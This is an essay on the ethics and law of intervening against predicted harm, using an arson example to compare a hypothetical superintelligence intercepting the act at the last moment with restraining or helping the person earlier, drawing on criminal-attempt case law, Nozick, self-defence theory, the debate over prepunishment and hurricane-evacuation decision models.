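# Last-moment interception versus early prevention of predicted harm

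## The stages of a harmful act and when it is under way

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that outperforms the most capable people at practically every kind of thinking, including predicting what people will do. Nobody has built one yet. If somebody does, it may foresee that a person is going to hurt someone, and may be fast enough to stop him at any point up to the last second. It could detain him, persuade him not to do it or take away his tools days ahead. Or it could leave him alone and block the harm when it comes, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a world-spanning "Sysop" doing.

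Predicted harm here means harm that a forecaster expects a particular person to do at a roughly known time, with a probability that may be high but is below certainty. The forecaster can predict the harm before the person plans it. For example, a good enough forecaster might foresee how a quarrel will end before either party does.

In the arson case, a man has held a grudge against his former business partner for months, after they fell out over money. On Monday, when he has only the grudge, a superintelligence foresees everything that follows. On Wednesday he decides to burn down the former partner's workshop. On Thursday he buys ten litres of petrol. At ten on Friday night he drives across town, pours the petrol over the workshop door, strikes a match and drops it. The door catches fire at once and the flames spread to the roof. The former partner, who has been sleeping in the loft since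 the business failed, is severely burned.

Interception means stopping a harmful act, or its effect, once the act is under way, without having constrained the person beforehand. The interceptor is whoever or whatever keeps watch and can block the act. Early prevention is any step taken before the act begins that makes the predicted harm less likely, whether by restraining the person, helping them or changing their surroundings. Early restraint is early prevention that limits what the person may do or where they may go.

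When to act and what to act on are independent questions, though people discussing the choice between last-moment interception and early prevention often treat them as one. The arson case has examples of nearly every combination of answers.

| What the interceptor acts on | Before Friday night | At the workshop door |
|---|---|---|
| The man's mind | A mediator settles the quarrel over money | A voice tells him that someone is asleep upstairs |
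| His liberty | Police detain him on Thursday | A guard pins him to the wall |
| His tools | The petrol station refuses to sell to him | The matches fail to light |
| The act | A new fence keeps him from reaching the door | Something knocks the match from his hand |
| The effect | The owner fits sprinklers | Foam smothers the flames |

How early an intervention comes does not determine how harsh it is. Mediation on Tuesday hardly burdens the man, while shooting him in the doorway is a last-moment interception that kills him. Sprinklers that the owner fits on Tuesday are also early prevention, and they don't restrict the man's freedom at all.

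### Where preparation ends

The definition of interception depends on the words "under way", and criminal courts have dealt with a closely related problem for well over a century. The law punishes failed attempts at a crime but not mere preparation, so judges have to decide where preparation ends and the attempt begins. *Proximity in Criminal Attempts*, a note in the law review of Victoria University of Wellington, traces the English cases on this question to one from 1855, about a baker who supplied underweight loaves to the parish poor. Baron Parke held that acts "remotely leading" towards an offence are not attempts, while acts "immediately connected" with it are. As the note points out, this restates the problem without supplying a test. Later judges and drafters supplied several tests, and in the arson case these place the start of the attempt days apart.

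The latest possible line is the last act, where an attempt exists only when the wrongdoer has done everything he needs to do himself. In the arson case that moment comes when the match leaves the man's fingers. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then chief justice of Massachusetts, gave the classic description in *Commonwealth v. Peaslee* (1901), which also concerned a planned arson. Lincoln Peaslee, a carriage painter in debt, had insured the contents of his building for much more than they were worth. In one room he set a block of wood in a pan of turpentine and surrounded it with turpentine-soaked wood shavings. The plan was to stand a slow-burning candle on the block, light it and leave. Peaslee offered a young employee $25 and then $50 to do it, but the employee refused. Later the two of them drove towards the building, but a quarter of a mile away Peaslee said he had changed his mind and turned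 back. Holmes wrote that if someone had lit the candle and the police had put it out, the would-be arsonist would have done his last act, like a man who fires at another and misses.

The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 3 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2017) found that no jurisdiction in the Anglo-American tradition requires the last act for an attempt. Holmes cited an English prosecution in which lighting a match beside a haystack was enough, even though the man gave up when he saw that someone was watching him.

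Holmes's own answer was a matter of degree. Some preparations come so near to the crime, and make it so probable, that they count as an attempt even though the person must still exert his will once more. Collecting materials in a room, with no present intent to light them, would be too remote. A man relying on his own hands had to intend the crime without much delay, at a time and place where he could carry it out. (The court set Peaslee's conviction aside because the indictment had left out his offer to the employee, but Holmes had no doubt that a better-drawn one could have succeeded.)

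This approach is called dangerous proximity, and the New York Court of Appeals applied it strictly in *People v. Rizzo* (1927). Charles Rizzo and three others, two of them armed, planned to rob a man named Rao of a payroll of about $1,200. They drove to the bank and to several building sites looking for him. Two policemen followed them and arrested all four when Rizzo jumped out and ran into a building. Neither Rao nor anyone else with a payroll was there, and apparently nobody had yet drawn the money from the bank. The judges had no doubt that Rizzo meant to rob Rao if he got the chance, and they warmly praised the police for preventing a serious crime. But they reversed the conviction because robbers could not come dangerously near to committing a robbery until they had found someone to rob. They compared the four to burglars arrested while searching the streets for a building they could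 not find.

The arsonist knows where his building is, so he is better placed to carry out his crime than Rizzo was. Buying petrol would still be too remote to count as an attempt. Standing at the door with the can, meaning to use it at once, meets Holmes's conditions. The drive to the building is harder to classify. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission describes a sliding scale, on which an earlier act can count as an attempt if the crime is graver or more likely. A Georgia court relied on the danger of dynamite to convict a man who had only entered a company's premises with it, intending to destroy a building. In D.C., judges upheld the convictions of armed and disguised bank robbers when one was a block from the bank and another up to four blocks away. With a person asleep in the loft, a court that took a similar approach might find an attempt while the arsonist was still several streets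 from the workshop.

*Rizzo* also shows that a rule about when to punish does not settle when to intervene. The court considered the police right to step in, even though the crime had not begun. The two questions have stayed close in practice because police officers who make an arrest need a charge to support it. The drafters of the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute by the American Law Institute, worried that if the law treated a crime as beginning only at a late stage, officers would have to either wait and perhaps see the crime committed, or move in and perhaps have nothing to charge. An interceptor that blocks the act without arresting anyone would not need a charge.

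John Salmond, a New Zealand judge, proposed in a 1902 textbook and again in a 1924 judgment that an act is an attempt if it shows its criminal purpose on its face, regardless of how near it is to the completed crime. Lawyers call this the unequivocality test. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission repeats an illustration in which the jury watches the conduct on silent film and has to work out from the pictures alone what the man is trying to do. Buying petrol or carrying it in a car at night would not reveal a plan to start a fire. Pouring it over a wooden door would leave little doubt, so under this test the attempt begins there.

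The unequivocality test could produce odd results. *Proximity in Criminal Attempts* describes a man who climbed into someone else's car and admitted that he meant to steal the battery, yet was not guilty of attempting to steal it, because people climb into cars for all sorts of reasons. New Zealand's appeal judges later added a separate requirement that the accused had "started out" to commit the offence, which the note calls absurd, and Parliament eventually dropped the test. The test is also a weak guide to when an act is under way, because a person's purpose can be clear when harm is not yet close. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission thinks that a locksmith who makes a tool for cracking one particular safe would probably satisfy the test. By the same reasoning, if the arsonist spent Tuesday evening building a device that could only be for starting fires, his purpose would be clear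 three days before any fire.

The earliest of the main lines is the Model Penal Code's substantial step. A court looks at how far the person has already gone, whereas under the proximity tests it looks at how far he still has to go. The step must strongly corroborate his criminal purpose. Scouting the scene can be enough. In one of the Commission's examples, a locksmith decides to rob the safe in a coin shop, visits the shop to check that the safe is still there, and tells a friend what he means to do. That would probably be an attempt under the Code, but under the older tests he would also have to make his tool, drive to the shop and get out of the car. So if the arsonist drove past the workshop on Wednesday evening to see when the lights went off, and bought his petrol the next day, he might be guilty of attempted arson by Thursday lunchtime.

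Twenty-four American state codes include the substantial step test, according to the same survey, although judges often apply it narrowly. In a 2006 Indiana case, a man had repeatedly told his neighbour that he would kill his wife. He drove to her workplace with an ice pick, a box cutter and binoculars, parked outside the door she would use, and fell asleep or passed out. The court held that he had not taken a substantial step. Legislators sometimes change the threshold for a single crime. Under the Massachusetts arson statute, as *Commonwealth v. Coutu* records, placing combustible material in or against a building with intent eventually to burn it is already an attempt, so the combustibles in Peaslee's room would have been enough.

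The last act is too late a starting point for defining interception, because it would exclude the most natural example, catching the hand that holds the match. The substantial step is too early, because if the crime is under way when the man buys petrol, stopping him at the till counts as interception and the contrast with early prevention disappears. Holmes's conditions for a man acting with his own hands come closest to what is needed. The arson is under way once the man is at the workshop with the means to burn it and has begun to use them, so it starts when he pours the petrol. Even late at night, stopping his car two streets away is early restraint.

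### Room to repent

Peaslee turned his horse round. Holmes called the chance to do so a *locus poenitentiae*, a place for repentance, and preserving that chance is one of the main arguments for drawing the line late. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission quotes the legal philosopher R. A. Duff on the principle behind this argument, that a legal system that treats citizens as autonomous agents should leave them as much freedom as possible to determine their own conduct. Police who arrest people for early steps may catch some whose intentions were only half formed and who would not have gone through with the crime.

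A legal system can protect people who abandon a crime in two ways. It can draw the line between preparation and attempt so late that someone who turns back on the way to the crime has committed no attempt, or it can draw the line early and excuse those who turn back after crossing it. The Model Penal Code takes the second approach through the defence of renunciation. Under the Code's text, reprinted by the open casebook library H2O, the renunciation must be voluntary and complete. It is not voluntary if it is even partly motivated by a new circumstance that makes detection more likely or the crime harder. It is not complete if the person is only postponing the crime or switching to a similar target.

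The arsonist has no defence if he drives on because he sees a patrol car outside the workshop, or if he decides that next Friday would be safer or that he would rather burn the former partner's van. He does have a defence if he sits in the car thinking about the loft and then takes the petrol home. *Attempts and Renunciations* (2015) argues for a more generous rule, with a full defence even for people who stop for reasons that aren't moral, but concedes that they might still deserve some lesser punishment for the risk they created.

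Under the Code, a person's renunciation is involuntary only if it is prompted by circumstances that were "not present or apparent" when he set out. A man who gives up because he has just noticed a hidden interceptor therefore renounces involuntarily. But if everybody has known for years that the interceptor is always there, a man who reaches the door, thinks of it and goes home has met no new circumstance. On the letter of the text, his renunciation could count as voluntary, whether or not he has repented in any ordinary sense.

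### Nozick on the decision still to come

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) approached the same subject through the ethics of war in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He was defending a minimal state that might grow out of private protection agencies, and needed to know whether such an agency could forbid people to join a rival that might one day become dangerous. The section "Preemptive Attack" starts from the common judgement that a country may strike first at a neighbour that is about to attack, but not at one that is merely growing stronger and might attack later.

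Nozick argues that a higher probability of harm does not explain why a country may stop an imminent attack but not earlier preparations for one. If a neighbour were spinning a roulette wheel that would inflict the damage of war with a probability of 0.025, the threatened country could act in self-defence. It could not attack the neighbour for arming itself, even if the chance of eventual war were the same. Applied to the arson case, this view allows people to stop a neighbour from letting off fireworks that have a one in forty chance of burning down the workshop, but not to lock up a man with a grudge because there is the same chance that he will come to burn it.

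Nozick distinguishes the cases by whether anyone still has to make a decision. The person who spun the wheel need do nothing more, while the country that is arming has to make a further choice before there is any wrong. Nozick then offers several principles of different strength.

Nozick first proposes, tentatively ("Perhaps the principle is something like this"), that an act is not wrong, and nobody may prohibit it, if it is harmless without "a further major decision to commit wrong". He immediately adds that the act may be prohibited if it is a planned prelude to the wrong, which people who cite the passage in favour of waiting can easily miss. The principle protects buying petrol for a lawnmower, even if having petrol in the garage makes arson more likely, but it doesn't protect buying petrol in order to burn down a workshop.

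A "stringent principle" would permit prohibiting only the last wrong decision necessary to produce the wrong. In the arson case, this protects the purchase, the drive and perhaps the pouring, up to the choice to drop the match. A principle "more stringent yet" would permit prohibiting only passing the last clear point at which the person could reverse that decision. A weaker principle would permit prohibiting any wrong decision and actions based on it, as well as dangerous actions that need no further wrong decision. Under this principle, the arsonist loses his protection on Wednesday, as soon as he has decided and begins to act on his decision.

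Only the two stringent principles resemble a rule of last-moment interception, and Nozick does not endorse either. He writes that "we need not decide here which principle is most appropriate", because even the weaker principle is enough to show that nobody may forbid people to join a rival agency. He also leaves for another occasion the theory that would explain why further decisions matter so much. The passage still gives the argument for waiting a precise form and some respectable precedent.

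Nozick's account also leaves unclear how to count decisions. He says in a footnote that some processes need no significant new decision, though they may need a person to reaffirm an old one. Dropping the match could be a new decision or a reaffirmation of Wednesday's. If the man settled everything on Wednesday and has only been carrying out that decision since, he has already made his last major decision when he buys the petrol, and even the stringent principle protects him very little. If he chooses afresh at the door, it protects him until then. Peaslee had bought and arranged everything, tried to hire help and come within a quarter of a mile of his target, and he was evidently still capable of deciding. That is some reason to count the later choices as real decisions, at least when people carry out the act themselves over several days.

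Nozick addresses a strong objection to holding back, which is that the party who refrains may be too weak to resist when the wrong comes. He replies that it is "not absurd" to forbid interference even then, where the early stages involve no commitment to wrong and the other side has good reasons for what it is doing. An interceptor that will be just as able to stop the fire on Friday as on Monday would not run this risk by waiting.

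A later section of the same chapter, "Preventive Restraint", applies these ideas to people whom others expect to commit crimes. Nozick allows that restraint "possibly will seem legitimate" to the extent that we view someone as a mechanism already in motion, incapable of a future decision. If the evil depends on wrong decisions that the person has not yet made, the earlier principles rule restraint out. Where restraint is permissible, those who impose it must compensate the person for the disadvantages, which for detention might mean something like a guarded resort hotel. Nozick concludes that there is little, if any, scope for legitimate preventive restraint. The roulette argument counts against a superintelligence treating the arsonist as a mechanism on the strength of a very good forecast. On that argument, what matters is whether he still has a decision to make, whatever the odds, and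 a highly predictable man can still have one.

### The last decision, the last act and the last safe moment

"The last moment" can mean three things. The last decision is the final choice the wrongdoer must make for the harm to happen. The last act is the final bodily movement he must make. The last safe moment is the latest time the interceptor can still reliably stop the harm. In the arson case as it stands, the last decision is the man's decision to let go of the match, and the last act, letting go, follows about a second later.

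The last safe moment depends on the interceptor and the surroundings at least as much as on the man. A device in the doorway that can smother a flame almost instantly might safely activate only after the match has landed. A police patrol six minutes away has to set off before he parks.

The man could instead use a candle like Peaslee's, which would have burned for three or four hours before it reached the turpentine. He lights it in the workshop at eight on Friday evening and goes home to bed. He has nothing left to decide or do for the fire to start, although he could still drive back and put the candle out. The fire starts at about midnight, and an interceptor that can pinch out a candle can safely wait until shortly before then. Nozick's two stringent principles, which gave almost the same answer for the match, now give answers hours apart. Under one of them the interceptor could step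 in when he lights the candle, while under the other it would have to wait until he no longer had time to return.

An electronic timer further lengthens the gap between the man's act and the harm. If he hides one in the workshop on Monday and sets it for Friday night, he has made his choice on Monday. An interceptor that waits until Friday to let him choose otherwise preserves only the chance that he will come back and undo what he did.

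The last decision can also come after the last act. Suppose he lights the candle at eight as a threat, telephones the former partner to demand money, and intends to return and put the candle out if the money arrives. It arrives at ten, but he decides to stay at home and let the candle burn, two hours after he lit it.

Waiting is a problem when the last safe moment to intervene comes before the person's last decision. The patrol six minutes away faces this problem whenever the man uses petrol and a match. By the time he makes his last decision, it is too late to save the loft. The officers must either act earlier, against someone who might still turn round, as Peaslee did, or accept that they may arrive after the fire has started.

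## The argument for waiting, premise by premise

A superintelligence that can smother a flame on the doorstep seems to escape the police patrol's dilemma, and the case for leaving the arsonist alone until Friday night starts from that advantage. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The interceptor can stop the act later as surely as it can now.
2. Intervening earlier costs the person freedom that intervening later would not.
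3. Until his last decision, the person may still change his mind.
4. Nobody may use force against a person unless the force is necessary.
5. So the interceptor should wait.

The argument depends mostly on reliability and necessity. If force will work just as well on Friday, nobody needs to use it on Thursday. Using it on Thursday anyway is wrong because it takes away the person's freedom, and that loss matters even when the forecast is good because the person might still change their mind.

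### What makes force necessary

Lawyers and philosophers have developed the idea of necessity mainly for self-defence, where someone who has hurt an attacker must show that nothing milder would have worked. Seth Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, argues that this test fails when the options differ in their chances of success. Suppose a defender can either disarm an attacker, breaking her rib, with a 0.5 chance of success, or shoot her dead, with a 0.9 chance. Always requiring the milder option would ignore the danger to the defender, but always allowing the most effective one would permit killing her even if disarming her had a 0.85 chance of success.

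Lazar therefore compares the options in pairs, and asks whether the extra protection that the more harmful one gives is worth the extra harm. If one option inflicts 10 units of harm to avert 10, and another inflicts 11 to avert the same 10, the eleventh unit is unnecessary because it achieves nothing. An option that inflicts 15 units to avert 14 also fails against the first, since five more units of harm bring only four more of protection. (The units are weighted, so that harm to a bystander counts for more than the same harm to the attacker.)

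Lazar compares options open to a defender at one moment, but the method also works for options spread over a week. On Thursday the interceptor can have the arsonist detained until Saturday, or it can wait until he strikes the match and then put it out. If both are certain to save the workshop, detention averts no more harm than waiting and takes away two days of the man's freedom. Detention is therefore unnecessary in the same way as the eleventh unit, however dangerous or determined he is.

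Force is therefore not yet necessary if the defender can reliably prevent the harm later. A more powerful interceptor can safely wait longer, so it must also wait longer before it may use force. A village constable might have to stop the man on Thursday, while a superintelligence might be able to wait until the match has landed.

Knowledge has a similar effect. Lazar judges necessity by the evidence available to the defender. In his example, a man shoots an attacker because he doesn't know that a hidden button under his desk would raise an impenetrable barrier. By this standard, the shooting is still necessary. A superintelligence would know about many more milder options, so it could claim much less often that it had none.

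This result holds only under two conditions. The first premise has to be literally true, because even a small loss of reliability matters when someone is asleep in the loft. If waiting adds a one in a thousand chance that the former partner dies, somebody has to decide whether avoiding that risk is worth two days of the man's liberty, and Lazar offers no formula for deciding. The later intervention also has to be no worse for the man than the earlier one. Two nights in a cell are milder if he is very likely to reach the door and the only way to stop him there is to shoot him.

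### Whether imminence matters in its own right

Most American states allow defensive force only when the threat is imminent and the force is necessary. If imminence matters in its own right, even an interceptor that is likely to fail later has a reason not to act on Thursday. If imminence is only a sign that force is necessary, waiting has no value of its own, and an unreliable interceptor may act as early as it needs to.

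Steinhoff (2015) reports in *Self-Defense and Imminence* that the American criminal law scholar Paul Robinson thought imminence only stands in for necessity, and that the word "imminent" in self-defence statutes is best read as modifying the necessity requirement. Richard Rosen, another legal scholar, argued that legislators require imminence because they fear that otherwise nobody could be sure the force was needed, so where the two requirements conflict, necessity should take priority. Supporters of this view often use a case that Robinson gave an early version of. In the philosopher Jeff McMahan's version, a gang breaks into a house, locks up the family and plans to kill them all the next day. If the family's best chance is to kill the gang members in their sleep, it seems absurd to make them wait until morning.

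Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, argues for dropping the imminence requirement. In one example, two astronauts, Carl and Denise, have each vowed to kill the other. Carl goes outside to make a repair, and Denise is about to cut his tether. He has two days of life support, so his death is not imminent, but no one could rescue him once he drifts away. Allhoff thinks Carl is permitted to shoot her. One could reply that the attack is imminent even though the death is not, and Allhoff accepts this as a reasonable reading.

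Allhoff also reviews cases in which judges rejected self-defence because the threat was not imminent, and finds that a lack of necessity would explain the results equally well. In a Nebraska case from 1978, a prisoner named Schroeder stabbed a sleeping cellmate who had threatened to collect a gambling debt by sexual violence, perhaps that night. Schroeder could have asked the warden for protection. In an Alaskan case from 1995, a fisherman shot a man in the back the morning after the man had attacked him and allegedly threatened to kill him. The fisherman had not sought help from the police. Allhoff concludes that imminence is useful in practice as a check on people who are too quick to think they have no alternative, but that it should not be required when they really have none.

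If imminence is not required, only the availability of other options protects a person who has not yet decided to do anything wrong. The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan describes a man, B, who is having an affair with the wife of his quick-tempered, armed friend A. B knows that A will kill him once A learns of the affair, but A suspects nothing and has no wish to hurt anyone. Allhoff first replies that B could move away or ask for police protection. If B truly had no other way to survive, however, Allhoff is inclined to say that B may kill A now, even though A is in much the same position as the arsonist on Monday, who has a grudge but no plan.

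Steinhoff defends imminence by reversing its relation to necessity. On this account, which draws on German law, an imminent attack triggers a version of the necessity test that is very hard on the attacker. The defender need not consider a milder method unless it is at least as safe and effective. Against someone who is only planning an attack, the defender needs a different justification, which Steinhoff calls a justifying defensive emergency. The defender must then accept some extra risk to use milder means, and the planner may be entitled to fight back.

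Steinhoff compares two would-be murderers. Carl walks up shouting threats and points a gun. Dave plans to commit a murder in two weeks, has bought a gun for it, and has gone to bed. Killing either man is almost certain to save the intended victim. A milder option, using a taser on Carl or confining Dave until the police arrive, has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. Steinhoff thinks the intended victim may shoot Carl, but would have to accept at least some extra danger, perhaps two or five percentage points, to avoid killing Dave. Steinhoff also points out that the gang is already attacking the family in the house by locking them in, so that example does not show that people may kill in self-defence before an attack.

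These arguments rely on facts about people. People planning to harm someone often have second thoughts, whereas someone drawing a gun rarely does. A frightened defender with a second to spare cannot weigh fine differences in risk, and people who strike early sometimes hurt the innocent. Steinhoff remarks that real murder plans do not come with a "teleprompter" giving the odds. A superintelligence would have something close to one, which weakens this case against acting early. But it also weakens the case for harsh measures at the last moment. Steinhoff allows the defender severe measures because of the panic and lack of time. An interceptor that can compare twenty ways of putting out a match before it reaches the ground is neither panicked nor short of time, so it should use the mildest.

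### Defenders who cannot wait

The reasoning for why a strong defender should wait can also justify a weak one in acting early. The Model Penal Code commentary, quoted by Allhoff, gives the example of an assailant who is leaving to fetch reinforcements. The defender may disable him now if that is the only way to avoid facing overwhelming numbers later. In Allhoff's more extreme version, the defender is locked in a cell with a single bullet, and twenty attackers will come unless he shoots the woman who is going to summon them.

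*State v. Norman* (1989) is the hardest real case that Allhoff discusses. For years, a North Carolina woman's husband had burned her, beaten her and forced her into prostitution. She shot him while he slept. The state's supreme court held that the jury did not need to consider self-defence, because no attack was under way and she had had time to find other help. She had left the house that night to take a grandchild to a neighbour, but an expert testified that she believed he would inevitably kill her. Whether or not she was right about her alternatives, the case shows that a weaker person's last safe chance to defend herself can come while the stronger one is asleep, so requiring her to wait until he attacks may amount to forbidding her to defend herself at all.

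Some international lawyers apply similar reasoning to states and call it the "last window of opportunity" standard. Under this standard, a state may strike first if its enemy is clearly committed to an armed attack and the state would otherwise lose its chance to defend itself effectively, even if the attack is still some way off. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, reports that most of its experts preferred this standard to a strict test of how soon an attack will come. The standard is controversial because governments can exaggerate both their enemy's commitment and their own weakness.

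Under this standard, how early a state may act depends on how well it can defend itself. A country that would lose its whole air force to a surprise raid has an early last window, while a country with a perfect missile shield would not reach its last window until the missiles were in the air. The superintelligence resembles the country with the shield. By Thursday the arsonist has decided and bought his petrol, so he may well be clearly committed, but the superintelligence could still stop him when he arrives. It would therefore fail the test for acting early, though the former partner might pass it if he knew of the plan and had nobody to protect him.

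### The chance to change one's mind

Philosophers have argued about the third premise most directly in a debate over whether it could be right to punish people for crimes they have not yet committed. Christopher New began the debate in 1992 with a story about a speeding fine, which Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells. Algy radios a policeman, Ben, to say that he will break the speed limit the next morning. Algy will pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket beforehand, but will flee the country if Ben waits until afterwards. Ben dates the ticket for the next day, collects a cheque from Algy's wife and cashes it at once. The next morning, Algy speeds as promised.

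New saw nothing obviously wrong with what Ben did, and suggested that people may reject such "prepunishment" only because they can't usually know who will offend. A natural objection is that Algy is still innocent when he pays. New replied that punishing somebody who hasn't committed the crime yet is different from punishing somebody who never commits it, which everyone condemns. If Ben waits, Algy will escape punishment altogether, which ought to trouble anyone who thinks offenders deserve it.

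Saul Smilansky answered in 1994 that respect for Algy as a moral agent requires leaving him the opportunity to refrain. Until Algy speeds, he can still keep to the limit, and Smilansky called this remaining time a "window of moral opportunity". New replied the following year that if Ben knows Algy won't change his mind, waiting for him to change it is an empty gesture. New argued that punishing Algy early takes account of his capacity to choose by recognising how he will use it.

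In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Kaiserman sides with New and offers a parallel. Suppose Algy has committed a crime and owns a time machine that he could use to go back and prevent it, but never will. Nobody would think this unused ability made it wrong to punish him, so Kaiserman asks why an unused ability to refrain from a future crime should be any different.

In *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007), Smilansky used the dispute to challenge compatibilists, who believe that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. He argued that if it is already settled that Algy will speed, a compatibilist has no principled reason to give him the chance not to. In *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment* (2010), Ryan Lake replied that the problem has little to do with determinism. Even if Algy's choice has no earlier cause, a time traveller could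 tell Ben what it will be, and waiting would seem just as pointless. And if Smilansky meant that Algy is unable to refrain from speeding because his choice is determined, many compatibilists disagree, because they think a person is able to do whatever he would do if he chose to.

Lake's own objection to prepunishment is that people should be able, at least in principle, to find their punishment reasonable, and this is hard for someone who still regards the crime as up to him. This objection does not depend on whether Algy is able to do otherwise. Lake adds that paying a fine in advance looks like buying permission to offend. Kaiserman rejects this point, since punishment afterwards doesn't make a crime permissible either, and replaces Algy's fine with a night in jail so that the punishment no longer resembles a fee.

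Gideon Yaffe (2011), in *Prevention and Imminence, Pre-Punishment and Actuality*, objects on other grounds. New had compared punishment to payment, which can come before or after the goods. Yaffe points out that people may pay for goods that may never arrive, whereas a punishment is just only if the crime actually happens. Philosophers disagree about whether future events are already part of the actual world. No judge can settle that question, so anyone who punishes early risks punishing a person for a crime that is not yet real, even if it is certain to happen.

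### From punishment to prevention

Much of this debate does not carry over to interception meant only to stop a fire. Tomlin observes in *Retributivism and Prepunishment* that prepunishment arguably requires excellent knowledge of two possible futures, with and without the punishment, and the crime has to happen in both. Prevention needs a forecast in which the crime happens only if nobody steps in. Ben fines Algy with no hope of slowing him down, while the police who detain the arsonist on Thursday hope that he will never commit the crime. They don't have to claim that he is guilty or deserves to be in a cell. Lake says explicitly that prevention is separate from punishment, and that respect does not require people to stand by if they can prevent a crime.

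Smilansky's window does apply to early restraint, which takes away the opportunity to refrain whether or not anyone calls it punishment. A man in a cell on Friday night can't decide to stay at home, or drive halfway to the workshop and turn back as Peaslee did. An interceptor that waits until he has dropped the match leaves him every chance to refrain and still saves the workshop.

New's reply also applies here. If the interceptor were certain that the man would go through with it, waiting would only give him a chance he was never going to take. But predicted harm is by definition less than certain. Suppose a forecast is right about 95 men in every 100. Detaining all 100 on Thursday would lock up five who would have turned back, and nobody can tell in advance which five. An interceptor that waited would never have to stop those five, because they would use the window to turn back.

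But waiting is more valuable at some points in the week than at others. Steinhoff cites psychological research suggesting that once people have tied an intention to a particular cue, the cue triggers the action almost automatically, and they find it very hard to stop. If so, a man is much more likely to reconsider on Wednesday evening or in the car than in the second before he drops the match. An interceptor that steps in when he starts to pour the petrol would therefore prevent few real changes of heart. This matters if waiting for the match would put the man in the loft at even slightly more risk.

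Yaffe denies that respect for autonomy explains why waiting matters. If a man has firmly resolved to do something, it is patronising to tell him that he may feel differently in an hour. Yaffe still thinks that people should sometimes wait, even when they are certain that the crime will happen. Part of the justification for harming an attacker is often that he would have deserved the same harm if he had carried out the attack. The attacker does not yet deserve that harm before he commits the crime, but the closer he has come to committing it, the closer the harm is to one that he deserves.

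Yaffe considers the objection that an undeserved harm may be no better for resembling a deserved one. A red shirt resembles red trousers more than a green shirt does, but that gives someone who needs trousers no reason to choose it. Yaffe answers that a person on the verge of a crime can already feel something like guilt for it, but admits that this answer may not be entirely satisfactory. This psychological claim rests mainly on introspection. The argument also applies only to interventions that harm the wrongdoer and are justified partly by what he would deserve. It might favour pinning the arsonist to the wall on Friday over jailing him on Thursday, but it doesn't help decide when to switch on the sprinklers.

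### Help that restrains nobody

So far the argument has compared restraint on Thursday with interception on Friday. The mediator who could settle the quarrel on Tuesday offers a third option. She doesn't detain the man, take anything from him or close any road, and he can send her away. If she succeeds, there will be no fire to stop, so nobody will need to use force.

This is an objection to the second premise, which is true of early restraint but not of early prevention in general. Steinhoff makes a related point when explaining why the law should treat planners and attackers differently. Before an attack is imminent, other people may still be able to talk the planner out of it, which is unlikely to work once he is drawing his gun. An interceptor that does nothing all week may therefore miss the chance to use the gentlest remedies.

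A supporter of waiting could repair the premise by limiting it to early restraint. But the argument would then show only that the interceptor should not restrain the man early, which is no reason to leave him alone. The necessity premise doesn't provide a reason either. Lazar treats necessity as a limit on harming people, so it does not rule out an option that harms nobody. The interceptor could arrange for a mediator to visit on Tuesday and still be ready at the door on Friday if she fails. As long as her visit does no harm and does not make interception less reliable, this is at least as good as only waiting, and better if she has some chance of succeeding.

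Some early help can do harm. A letter telling the man that a superintelligence expects him to commit arson would reveal that it has been watching him, and might humiliate him or harden his grudge. A warning that it will stop him is partly a threat. If the superintelligence knows which sentence will make him drop the plan, and has somebody say it to him at the right moment, he may have less choice than he would have had at the workshop door. These are reasons to prefer help that he can recognise and refuse, such as an open offer to mediate a dispute that both men already know about. Trials would be needed to find out whether such help reduces violence.

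## Prediction confidence and remaining options as the act approaches

Suppose a man with a grudge pours petrol on someone's door at ten on Friday night. On Monday, an interceptor can still contact a mediator, the petrol station or the police, but the grudge is its only evidence. By the time it can see the petrol on the door, it has seconds left to act. Each day in between, it gets better evidence about what the man will do but loses some of the ways to stop him.

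David Collingridge described the same problem for governments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, they can easily change it, but they can't tell what harm it will do. By the time they can tell, it is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, arises only when the controller loses power as it gains knowledge. A police patrol six minutes away faces it, but an interceptor that can put out a match on Friday night can wait to learn more without losing its power to act.

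Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more. It exists only if what you learn could change the decision. If the police would detain a man on Thursday whatever they learned before then, waiting would not improve their decision.

### Waiting for a better forecast

Officials who order hurricane evacuations regularly face this tradeoff, and researchers have measured both sides of it. *Roads or Radar* (Kim and Bickel, 2008) models it as a series of decisions. At each stage, an official can ignore the storm, evacuate people or wait. Ignoring the storm costs nothing unless it hits. Evacuation costs money either way, and starting late usually leaves more people in danger. Waiting costs little more than monitoring and leaves the same three choices at the next stage. The official works backwards from landfall to find the choice with the lowest expected cost at each stage.

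In this model, the average of tomorrow's possible estimates equals today's estimate, so if the chance of a strike is 20 per cent now, the official has no reason to expect a lower figure tomorrow. Waiting helps because the estimate will probably change, and if it falls far enough the official can avoid a needless evacuation. But the estimate changes little at first. Kim and Bickel note that it is usually difficult to tell more than about 30 hours ahead whether a threatening storm will strike a particular place. Close to landfall, the estimate moves towards 0 or 100 per cent.

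Large cities can't wait that long, because evacuating them takes too much time. Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, used past storm tracks to calculate the false alarms and expense that early decisions cause. If officials accept no more than a 10 per cent chance of failing to evacuate before a storm that strikes, at least 76 per cent of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places over 90 per cent. Deciding 48 hours ahead instead of 72 could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average. Evacuating one group of Marine Corps bases in North Carolina cost about $30 million to $50 million, according to Taylor (2007).

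Officials can reduce this waste by paying for faster evacuation, so that they can decide later, or for better forecasts, so that they know more when they decide. Kim and Bickel call these options roads and radar. Forecasts have already improved. The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* gives the radius of a circle around the predicted position that would have contained two-thirds of its recent errors. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 200 nautical miles five days ahead, 95 three days ahead and 25 twelve hours ahead. In 2007 it was 99 nautical miles at 36 hours, so forecasts of a storm's path three days ahead are now about as accurate as 36-hour forecasts were then. Regnier's percentages would probably be lower today.

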